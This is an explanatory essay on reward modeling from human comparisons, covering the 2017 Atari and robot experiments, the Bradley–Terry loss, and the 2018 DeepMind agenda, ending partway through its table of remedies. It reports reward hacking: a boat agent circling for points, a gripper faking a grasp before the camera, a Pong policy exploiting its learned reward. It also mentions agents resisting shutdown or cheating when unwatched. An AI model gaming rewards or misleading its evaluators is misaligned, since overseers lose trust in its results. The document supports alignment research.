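# Reward modeling from human comparisons as an alignment bet made before language models

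## What the bet was and which rivals it had

Reward modeling is a way to train an AI system on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People judge samples of what the system does, and a separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The system is then trained to increase the score the reward model gives it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried the method in 2017 on video games and simulated robots. A year later, a DeepMind-led group made it the centre of a plan for keeping very capable systems in line with what their users want. The method has since become best known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard step in turning a language model into a chatbot.

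In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a plan for addressing the alignment problem, which they put as a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" They dealt only with one agent and one user, setting aside whose intentions should count and how to combine those of different people.

### Training by reward, and where the reward comes from

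Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. An agent, meaning a program that controls a robot, a game character or a cursor, works through a task one step at a time. At each step it takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses: a function that takes the history so far (every past action and observation) and returns a probability for each possible next action. The record of a run, observations and actions in order, is a trajectory. Finally there is the reward, a single number at each step, and training adjusts the policy so that the total rises. Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1, the agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

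Games have a score that can serve as the reward, but most useful work does not. Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the standard illustration in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they asked how to reward a robot for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and no sensor measures whether a table is clean. Suppose the designer instead rewards the robot for having fewer objects in its camera's view. A robot that sweeps the plates onto the floor would score as well as one that washes and stacks them, and so would one that turns its camera to the wall.

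OpenAI once trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for passing over buoys along the track. The agent found a small lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing, and it circled there for points without finishing the race. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike, who led DeepMind's agent alignment team, compared this with Move 37, a move that turned the game when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Both programs did something no person would have done, but only AlphaGo's move served the intended goal. A usable reward therefore has to capture the goal closely enough to penalize circling in the lagoon while still allowing moves like Move 37.

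Evans (2017), in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, listed three ways to tell a reinforcement learner what to do: the designer writes the reward by hand, the agent learns from demonstrations, or a person gives rewards while the agent learns. Christiano and colleagues objected to all three. Handwritten rewards can go wrong, as in the table example. Demonstrations don't work when people can't easily show the agent what to do, as with a many-jointed robot whose body is unlike a human's. Having a person give every reward takes too much human time, because agents then needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

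The same terms apply to language models. The history is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the model is the policy. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. It can then continue almost any document, but it may follow a question with more questions, since its training text contains many lists of questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example answers, usually written by people. Nobody judges the model's own output in either stage. RLHF adds that judgement to a model that has already learned a great deal, whereas the game-playing agents of 2017 had no comparable training beforehand.

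### From a blog post to language models

Paul Christiano, the researcher most closely tied to the idea's early development, dates his first post on it to 2015. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he recalls the view he held then and still holds, that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment have people evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train the model to produce actions that earn high evaluations. His undated Arbital essay *Efficient feedback* already contains most of the method. Users of a question-answering system rate its answers, and an "evaluator" learns to predict the ratings and trains the system in their place, as both are trained at the same time. Christiano was unsure whether the evaluator should give absolute scores or compare answers. The advantage he saw in comparisons was that a judge can keep saying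 which of two answers is better as the system improves, while a scale of scores would need constant readjustment.

Most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to before 2017, and many of those working on alignment, thought that training on human evaluations was too expensive to be practical. Their reasoning can be reconstructed from Arbital's essay. A set of labelled photographs can train any number of image classifiers, but feedback on a system's own answers mostly helps that one system, and people have to keep supplying more as the system changes and its answers do too. Reinforcement learning also needs so much experience that having people evaluate all of it looks absurd. One person watching a thousand hours of play, at forty hours a week, would need about half a year to train a single agent.

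Christiano expected simple versions of the approach to run into deeper problems, and perhaps to prove unworkable, because judging consequences is hard and because a system that behaves well until it has the chance to do damage may then do it too fast for anyone to correct. Few people took an interest in those problems while they believed that the basic method would never work at all. By his account, he worked on the basic method largely to make work on the fixes possible.

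Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He first thought of testing the idea with simulated feedback, which would have shown that an agent could learn from a practical amount of it, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human judgements would be more convincing. Christiano and colleagues then had people without expertise compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of a person's time was enough for agents to learn most of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks without seeing the true reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model predicted the reward for the rest. These results answered the objection that human feedback would take too much time, though only for games and simulations.

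Leike and colleagues then made reward modeling the basis of a research agenda. They split alignment into learning what to achieve (the reward model) and learning how to achieve it (the policy). They assumed that models can learn human intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge outcomes than to produce the right behavior. They also proposed using models trained this way to help people judge more capable ones.

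As early as mid-2017, Christiano and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a language model prototype using LSTMs, a type of network that later language models abandoned, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around the same time, thought language was the most important domain to study. In 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project in 2019. The next year, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used human comparisons to train a model to write summaries (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*). *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the use of RLHF on language models back to the 2018 agenda and follows it from summarization through question answering and web browsing to general chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

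They also point out that the move left behind tasks with a clear definition of success, such as steering a robot. A researcher working with a game can hide the score from the agent, train on human feedback alone, and check the result against the score afterwards. Answers to open questions have no such score. The worry about the cost of human feedback has shrunk but not gone away. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) still fit a reward model to people's choices, and their main result is a large reduction in the feedback that RLHF needs.

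### The rivals in 2018

A bet, in the sense that matters here, is a choice of research direction made before the evidence was in. Leike and colleagues were open about making one. They thought reward modeling the most promising direction available, said that its success was not guaranteed, and warned readers against taking it for a plan that would achieve alignment if someone carried it out. They also described the alternatives and gave their reasons for preferring their own:

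- Imitation learning has the agent copy what people do. The examples must come from experts, and even a perfect copy is only as good as the person it copies.
- Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's behaviour to the reward that would explain it. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere.
- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the problem as a game in which the person knows the reward, the machine does not, and both act to maximise it. The designer still has to supply a starting guess about which rewards are likely.
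- Myopic reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise only its immediate feedback, which gives it no incentive for long plans. The burden of foreseeing long-term effects then falls on the person.
- Imitating expert reasoning copies the steps of an expert's thinking as well as the result. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, the model would ask itself about the population, how many pineapples a Dane eats in a year, and how long shops and kitchens store them.
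- Debate sets two copies of a model to argue a question before a human judge. It depends on truth being easier to defend than falsehood.
- Agent foundations is mathematical work on what an ideal agent is, including one that forms part of the world it reasons about. A gap would remain between its formal solutions and the systems that people train.

Lucas Perry, who interviewed Leike for the Future of Life Institute, associated agent foundations with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and both kinds of inverse reinforcement learning with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Leike described DeepMind's safety work as a portfolio of approaches, since nobody knew which would work.

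"Rival" is a little strong for some of these approaches. Inverse reinforcement learning is arguably reward modeling with behaviour as the feedback, as Leike and colleagues noted, and debate came from Irving, who was also running OpenAI's work on language models and human feedback at the time. The real disagreements were over what a person should have to supply and whether to experiment at all.

The case for reward modeling rests on credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a result. Someone who demonstrates a task must already have solved that problem, and someone who rewards each action as it happens must solve it on the spot. In reward modeling, the person judges the outcome and leaves credit assignment to training. Leike gave the example of a backflip, which he could not do himself but could recognise when he watched a video of an agent. If judging a task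 is easier than doing it, the agent can become better than its teacher. The argument is weaker where good outcomes are hard to recognise.

The choice between theory and experiment was partly a matter of timing. Leike had written his doctorate on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer could run, and he moved to experiments once deep reinforcement learning began to succeed. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said he moved because theory did not apply well to the methods that were working. He also said he did not think safety could be added late, so safety researchers had to work inside the projects that build advanced AI. The bet therefore included a guess that researchers could learn something about much stronger systems from experiments on those of 2018, which a supporter of agent foundations could reasonably doubt.

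### Five ideas in one bet

Reward modeling from human comparisons combined five ideas that can succeed or fail separately, so it is hard to assess as a whole. At first, there seems to be a strong case for calling it the most successful alignment bet made before language models, because so many chatbots were trained with RLHF.

1. Learning from comparisons: people say which of two behaviours is better, and give no scores or demonstrations. This comes from the 2017 experiments. The 2018 agenda left open which form of feedback would work best.
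2. A separate reward model: the network that predicts human approval is distinct from the policy. Leike and colleagues wanted the separation so that people could inspect the goal apart from the behaviour, and so that a better learning algorithm could slot in without new feedback on every step.
3. A sequential agent: the system acts over many steps in an environment, and each action changes what it meets next. Leike expected that people would want more than question-answering systems, and took as his target anything a person can do with a mouse and keyboard.
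4. Recursion: models already trained by reward modeling help people judge the next, more capable one. A person who could not read and assess a whole generated novel might manage with assistants that summarise the plot and check the prose.
5. Scaling to superhuman systems: the method goes on working when the system outperforms people across a wide range of tasks. For Leike and colleagues this was a requirement, and a method that failed it could only be a stopgap.

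A company can use human comparisons and a reward model to build a popular chatbot without trying recursion. Wide adoption is therefore good evidence that learning from comparisons works, but much weaker evidence that the method can align systems whose work people cannot judge without help.

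## How pairwise comparisons become a reward function

When a person compares two clips, their click records which one they preferred, but not how strongly or because of which moment. A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a numerical reward at every step. To turn clicks into rewards, Christiano and colleagues needed an assumption about how people choose, which they took from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

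### The Bradley–Terry model

In the Bradley–Terry model every item has a hidden score, and the chance that a judge picks one item over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Chess ratings use the same idea: the gap in Elo points between two players gives an estimate of how often one will beat the other. For Christiano and colleagues the items were clips, and a clip's score was the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicted for its steps. If R(A) and R(B) are the sums for clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

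P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. Then exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72, and the chance that the person picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.731. Sums of 102 and 101 would give the same answer. Equal sums give 0.5, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993.

That last figure is too high for real people, who sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. In the example, the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708, and no prediction can exceed 0.95.

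Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights until its predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − Σ [ μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A) ]

The sum runs over the comparisons collected so far, and μ records each answer, so if the person picked A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. In the example, leaving out the 10% correction, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. The correction also limits the harm from wrong clicks by capping what any click can add to the loss at about 3. Without it, one wrong click on a pair with a gap of 10 would add 10.

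A comparison records which clip a person preferred, but not which steps in it mattered. Training on a single comparison raises the predicted reward of every step in the preferred clip by the same amount and lowers it for every step in the other clip. The model learns to predict different rewards for different steps only over many comparisons. In a driving game, passing a car appears mostly in clips that people preferred, while empty road appears in both preferred and rejected clips, so the model comes to predict a high reward for passing and an ordinary one for empty road.

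### Why not ask for scores or demonstrations

People could instead rate each thing the agent does. In TAMER, a system from 2009, a trainer watches the agent and signals approval, disapproval or neither, and the system learns to predict those signals. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes how designers disagree about what such a signal means. TAMER treats it as a fixed reward for the action, while COACH, a later system, treats it as a judgement relative to how the agent currently behaves, so the same action earns less praise as the agent improves. Tests with simulated trainers showed that learning can fail if the designer picks the wrong interpretation. Comparisons mostly avoid this problem, because a shift in the judge's standards affects both clips.

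Comparisons also seem to be easier for people. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task went to 100 people, and a random draw decided whether a person gave numbers or picked the larger of two items. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons, by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted the errors. Five of the tasks had right answers:

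| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

The other two tasks, rating advertising taglines and search results, had no right answer. On these tasks, people who compared items were faster than people who scored them, and disagreed with one another slightly less often.

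A comparison still carries at most one bit of information, while a score can carry more. Shah and colleagues worked out when the lower noise of comparisons makes up for the lost information. If people make n judgements about d items, the average squared error of the estimates is dσ²/n for scores, where σ² is the variance of the judges' errors. The error for comparisons also shrinks as 1/n but with a different constant, so comparisons are more accurate only if their noise is low enough. The constant grows when items are far apart relative to the noise, because a pair that always comes out the same way shows the order of the items but not the distance between them. They advised trying both methods first on a few items with known answers.

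Christiano and colleagues said they used comparisons mainly because people judged more consistently that way, but they reported this as an observation, without figures. In a separate experiment, they trained the reward model to predict each clip's exact total reward, taken from the simulator, instead of a choice between clips. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari games, where they had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. The experiment therefore favours comparisons as training data on some tasks, even when the scores contain no human error.

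Demonstrating a task requires more of a person than comparing attempts at it. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) pointed out in *APRIL* that inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's demonstration and assumes it is the best possible.

Expert demonstrations and comparisons also leave different things about the reward undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each could reveal with unlimited data. Watching a perfect expert shows only which actions are best. Comparisons can reveal much more, especially when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge always picks the clip with the higher reward, comparisons show only the order of the clips, but if the judge errs as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, they also show how far apart the rewards are, because a clip that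 beats another 73% of the time must have a reward higher by 1.

The distances between rewards matter when outcomes are uncertain. Someone who knows only that a win beats a draw and a draw beats a loss can't tell whether to give up a certain draw for an even chance of winning. However, the result of Skalse and colleagues depends on judges erring exactly as the formula assumes, and the 10% correction was added because people don't.

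### Ties, unreadable clips, cycles and constants

The contractors who judged the clips could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". For a tie, μ assigns one half to each clip, and the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.5. Christiano and colleagues threw out the pairs marked "can't tell". Their instructions for a task of keeping a pendulum upright warned of many ties, where both pendulums had fallen, and many "can't tells", where the pendulum was off the side of the screen. Throwing out unreadable pairs is reasonable, but it gives the reward model no direct evidence about behaviour that people can't make out.

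These answers also leave out how strongly the person prefers a clip. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) replaced them with numbers anywhere between 0 and 1 and reported higher rewards on simulated robot tasks. But they computed the numbers from the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show that people can supply such numbers consistently. Their formula also bases the strength of a preference on the winning clip's reward rather than the gap between the two clips' rewards, so a choice between two excellent, nearly equal clips would count as a strong preference.

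Cycles are harder to deal with. Christiano and colleagues said that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. No reward function can do this for someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, because B's total would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's. The contractors' instructions could easily produce such a cycle. For the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further to the right or, if the clips were roughly tied on that, the one in which the centre was higher. Suppose the centre moves 10 cm in clip A, 9 cm in B and 8 cm in C, with A the lowest and C the highest, and a contractor treats a difference of 1 cm as a rough tie. Then B beats A on height, C beats B on height, and A beats C on distance.

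Given one answer for each of these pairs, the reward model fits best by predicting the same total reward for all three clips. It would make the same prediction if the contractor had marked three ties, so its predictions don't distinguish a firm but circular preference from no preference. Several people with different priorities can also produce a cycle between them even if each is consistent, and Christiano and colleagues had more than one contractor labelling the same run.

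Adding a constant to the reward causes less trouble. All the clips in a task had the same length, so an extra 5 at every step adds the same amount to both sums and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Such comparisons can't reveal the constant, so Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. A constant is harmless to the policy if every run has the same length. If a robot could end a run by falling over, a positive constant would encourage it to stay up, and a negative one would encourage it to fall. Early endings also gave away information about the task, which is why Christiano and colleagues had removed them.

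### The 2017 algorithm

Training agents on people's preferences was already several years old by then. Akrour and colleagues worked on swarm robotics, where an expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate what it should do, because the goal concerns the whole swarm. In their method, the robot performs a run, the expert ranks it against the best run so far, and the system updates its estimate of what the expert values. This estimate is a weighted sum of the time the robot spends in various states. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small test problems, one about driving an underpowered car up a hill and the other about cancer treatment.

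Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced whole runs with pairs of short clips that began from the same state. They kept a range of guesses about the expert's intended policy, and asked the expert, which was a program, about situations in which two of those guesses led to clearly different behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues said that their algorithm took the same basic approach as Akrour's and that their way of collecting feedback closely followed Wilson's. Their contribution was to scale up the method, using neural networks instead of hand-designed features, real people instead of Wilson's program, and far more complex tasks. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but because the clips being compared were short, people spent less than ten times as long giving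 feedback.

Three processes run side by side, and none waits for the others to finish:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from those runs and sends them to a person, who compares them.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons, and the updated model supplies the rewards for the policy.

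The reward therefore keeps changing while the policy learns from it. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms, which improve the policy directly in small steps, because these work better than others when the reward changes.

Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a question. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. The two clips in a pair, unlike Wilson's, usually began from different situations, so one could look better just because it started from a better position. The instructions therefore asked contractors to ignore how the agent had reached its starting position and judge only what happened in the clip.

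The reward model was an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, and the system rescaled and averaged their predictions. The system also used the ensemble to help choose which pairs of clips to show people. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each network predict which clip the person would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions differed most.

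The algorithm collected human comparisons most often at the start of training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were of behavior from an untrained policy, and the rate then fell steadily. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward from the beginning and saved some comparisons for situations it would reach later.

### What the experiments found

The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, with the true reward hidden from the agent. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues also blacked out the score on the screen. They compared agents trained on human answers with agents trained on answers from a simulated judge, which always picked the clip with the higher true reward, and with agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

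On the robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Human labels ranged from half as useful as the simulated judge's to equally useful, depending on the task, except on Ant, a four-legged robot. There, human labels were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to walk. Agents trained on 1,400 simulated labels slightly outperformed agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that this was because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to a reward later, which makes learning easier.

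Atari games were harder, and took 5,500 human labels each. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 simulated labels matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but did not match it. Human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often performed about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. On Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because a clip of a second or two is hard to follow. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly in *Learning through human feedback* that the system "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert and Breakout.

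In Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars, the agent trained on human comparisons beat the baseline, a reinforcement learning algorithm called A3C. A3C struggled because an agent moving at random hardly ever passes a car, while people rewarded any progress towards passing one. The baseline was weak here, though, since DQN, an older algorithm, did about as well as human feedback when it trained on the true score.

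Each result for human feedback comes from a single run, while the results for the simulated judge are averages over five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Training on learned rewards was also less stable than training on true ones. The advantage on Ant and the modest shortfalls on some Atari games may therefore be partly luck. On two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback instead of an outsider because time was short.

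The experiments that mattered most for the method's purpose had no true reward to check the results against. The researchers taught the Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, with 900 comparisons made in under an hour. They also taught a two-legged robot, Half-Cheetah, to run on one leg with 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars with about 1,300. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience, and a reward the team spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip. The researchers both taught these tasks and judged whether the agents had learned them, so the only evidence of success is their own judgment and the videos.

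Human feedback was also limited by what the judge could see. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. The team solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that using the method on an Atari game cost about $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage, and about $25 to rent a machine with one graphics processor for a day. They concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost about as much as labour. The estimate covers a single successful run and leaves out the researchers' own time.

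### Taking the method apart

Christiano and colleagues then ran ablation tests, removing one component at a time to see which were needed. All of these tests used the simulated judge.

On the robot tasks, the system would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same results with single frames than with short clips. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Very short clips saved little time, because people needed a moment to understand what they were looking at. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which judging time had begun to grow in proportion to length.

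Choosing questions by disagreement did worse than expected, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and left to future work a better criterion, which is how much the answer to a question would teach the reward model. Disagreement among three networks is a poor guide to that if, for example, they disagree about odd clips that the policy will hardly ever produce again. Wilson and colleagues had found that choosing questions actively could be much more efficient than choosing at random, but they tested this on four small benchmarks with a simulated expert. Researchers are still working on the better criterion. *CRED* (2026) picks the pair of runs whose comparison should reduce uncertainty about the reward the most, and also varies the environment to find more informative pairs.

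In the most important ablation, the reward model trained only on comparisons from the start of training, and it captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The simulated judge never made a mistake, so human error can't explain this. Leike, Martic and Legg argued that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations it has had no feedback on, and it can overestimate them. Training then steers the agent towards those situations, an early case of a policy exploiting a learned reward. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

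## The 2018 plan: its two assumptions and ten proposed remedies

By 2018, reward modeling had worked on games and simulated robots, as long as people kept correcting the reward model. Leike and colleagues wanted to extend it to tasks that have no score, such as answering emails, writing software or running a business. Their case rested on two assumptions, about what a model can learn and what a person can judge.

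### Assumption 1: a model can learn what the user wants

Leike and colleagues worded Assumption 1 as "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." They reasoned that most people learn what others want without a formal definition, so learning intentions can't be too hard. Given enough labelled pictures, machine learning models had also learned concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. Some intentions may have no precise definition, in which case a model has to learn them.

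They knew that neural networks did badly on inputs unlike their training data and could be fooled by slightly altered pictures, but they thought these problems were compatible with the assumption. The comparison with cats and dogs makes reward modeling look easier than it is, though. A picture classifier needs to be right about the pictures people usually take, while a reward model needs to be right about any behaviour the policy might try. Training also pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly, whether or not the score is right.

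Later evidence for Assumption 1 is mixed. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to predict human preferences, using around 15 million examples from public forums. With more data and larger models, the predictions got better at catching deceptive features of an answer. Larger models also got better at questions with definite answers. Predictions of subjective preferences collected from a few people or AI judges did not improve with scale. These results support Assumption 1 for standards that many people share, but less so for the tastes of one person, and the 2018 plan was about a single user.

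### Assumption 2: judging is easier than doing

Assumption 2 is that, for many tasks people care about, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" could mean needing less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or something closer to its meaning in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. One example from that field is finding a round trip that visits every town on a road map exactly once. Every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. Most computer scientists believe that many such problems are harder to solve than to check, and Leike and colleagues took this as support for their assumption. The support is only by analogy, because there is no definite test for a business plan as there is for a route.

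The 2018 plan assumes that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it, but it lists yes-or-no questions as an exception. If someone asks whether 8,051 is a prime number and the system answers "no", judging that answer is as hard as answering the question. According to the plan, the assumption holds again as soon as the user also wants an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to check than to produce. "No, because it is 83 times 97" takes one multiplication to check. This argument works less well when no short explanation exists. The number 8,053 is prime, and the simplest way to confirm it is to try dividing by every prime up to 89. The argument is weaker still for many practical questions, where an explanation can be persuasive but wrong.

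In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike gave a book of moral philosophy as a harder case. He could judge how novel or interesting it was, but he did not know how to judge whether it changed his values in the right direction. For tasks that are merely too large or technical for one person, the plan relied on recursion, in which earlier models help with the judging.

Assumption 2 has held up so far partly because models still produce work that people can follow. In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay looking back on 2025, Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote that researchers could still read and understand what their models did, and he called this alignment "on easy mode". He also reported little progress on hard tasks that lack a clear test of success, although his team had spent much of the year on them.

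### Separating the goal from the behaviour

Separating the reward model from the policy lets researchers ask which one went wrong when an agent misbehaves. A policy trained directly on feedback combines the two, so a failure could mean either that it learned the wrong goal or that it pursues the right one badly.

The split was also meant to help people trust the result. Researchers can compare a reward model's scores with the user's judgements before they rely on any agent trained with it. Leike and colleagues showed such a check on nine Atari games, using the true game score for comparison. The learned reward tracked the score well in some games, including BeamRider and Hero, and poorly in others, including Breakout and Private Eye.

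They also argued that, if Assumption 2 is true, a reward model should be easier to interpret and debug than a policy. That doesn't follow, because even if a person finds a goal easier to recognise than to achieve, a network that has learned to recognise it need not be easier to understand. In language-model training the two networks are often about the same size. Asghari and colleagues started their reward models from the same nine-billion-parameter network as the policy and replaced only its last layer, so that it gave a single number instead of predicting the next word.

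A reward model's output is easier to test, however, because it is one number for each answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them, and that there were new biases related to answer order and the styles of particular models. Inspecting the goal separately therefore reveals faults even when the network's inner workings remain obscure.

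Leike and colleagues also proposed splitting the policy itself into two parts. One would write a plan that a person could read and approve, and the other would carry it out.

### The existence proof

The plan aimed to deal with what Leike and colleagues called specification problems, in which an agent has an incentive to do something the user doesn't want. An agent might prevent people from switching it off, cause irreversible side effects, or cheat when nobody is watching. The researchers hoped a correct reward function would remove all these incentives, so they would not have to solve each problem separately.

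They supported this hope with a short proof that such a reward function exists. Let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends and avoids every specification problem. If H is not empty, a reward function can give the agent a reward every few steps if its history so far is in H, and nothing otherwise. An agent that misbehaves stops receiving rewards, so any optimal policy for this reward function will stay within H.

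The proof takes H as given, but nobody can write H down. It also needs slightly more than a non-empty H, because if the world involves chance, even the best policy may sometimes end up outside H, and no reward can prevent that.

Leike and colleagues listed what remained open in practice:

- whether the reward model is large enough to represent the correct reward;
- whether it can learn that reward from a reasonable amount of data;
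- whether its predictions hold in new situations;
- whether training produces a policy that behaves closely enough to H.

Assumption 1 covers the reward model's size, data and predictions, but not the training of the policy, so the plan could fail even if both assumptions were true.

### The limits they set

Leike and colleagues considered only one agent and one user and left open whose preferences should count. They claimed that the method would work with any ethical outlook if people supplied enough feedback, though the amount needed might depend on the outlook. They aimed to be confident that new systems were more aligned than existing ones, and did not promise to solve every safety problem. Training aligned agents also had to be about as cheap and effective as training other agents, so that developers would have no incentive to build unaligned ones.

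The restriction to one user drew an objection almost at once. In the comments under Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a post on the forum LessWrong announcing the paper, Wei Dai argued that a person's judgement is reliable only in a narrow range of situations. A very capable agent might change the user's surroundings so much that the user's judgements no longer made sense, yet keep learning from them. Leike agreed that the problem was important and said that DeepMind was thinking about it. He left it out because he considered aligning one agent with one user the hardest technical part.

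Dai answered that the two problems can't be separated so neatly. Outside the range where a user's judgement is reliable, it is unclear what being aligned with that user would mean. This is a serious gap in a plan meant to scale to superhuman agents, but it matters less for an assistant that writes emails, where the user is judging familiar work.

### Five challenges

Leike and colleagues identified five obstacles, any of which could stop reward modeling from scaling:

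1. **Amount of feedback.** People have to be able to supply enough judgements within a realistic budget.
2. **Feedback distribution.** The reward model learns from situations the agent has met, but it also has to be right about situations the agent hasn't met. Otherwise it can't draw the agent towards good ones or keep it away from bad ones.
3. **Reward hacking.** The agent earns a high reward without doing what the user wanted. It may exploit a mistake in the reward model (reward gaming) or interfere with the process that computes the reward (reward tampering).
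4. **Unacceptable outcomes.** Some mistakes are too costly to make even once, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient. The agent has to learn about them without trying them.
5. **Reward-result gap.** Even if the reward is correct, training may produce a policy that doesn't maximise it, for example because the agent explored too little.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" calls reward gaming possibly the greatest weakness of its approach. A better reward model would solve the problem in principle, but the paper leaves open whether anyone could make one good enough.

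### What became of the ten remedies

Leike and colleagues matched ten remedies to these challenges and presented them as directions to explore. Language-model training has taken up some of them much more than others:

| Remedy | What it meant in 2018 | Challenges it was for | Did language-model training take it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online feedback | People keep judging while the policy trains | Amount, distribution, hacking | Yes, usually in rounds |
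| Off-policy feedback | People judge situations the agent hasn't met | Hacking, unacceptable outcomes | Partly, through synthetic data |
| Existing data | Models learn from films and writing that people have already made | Amount | Yes, through pretraining |
| Hierarchical feedback | People judge the details and the whole separately | Amount | Tried, with mixed results |
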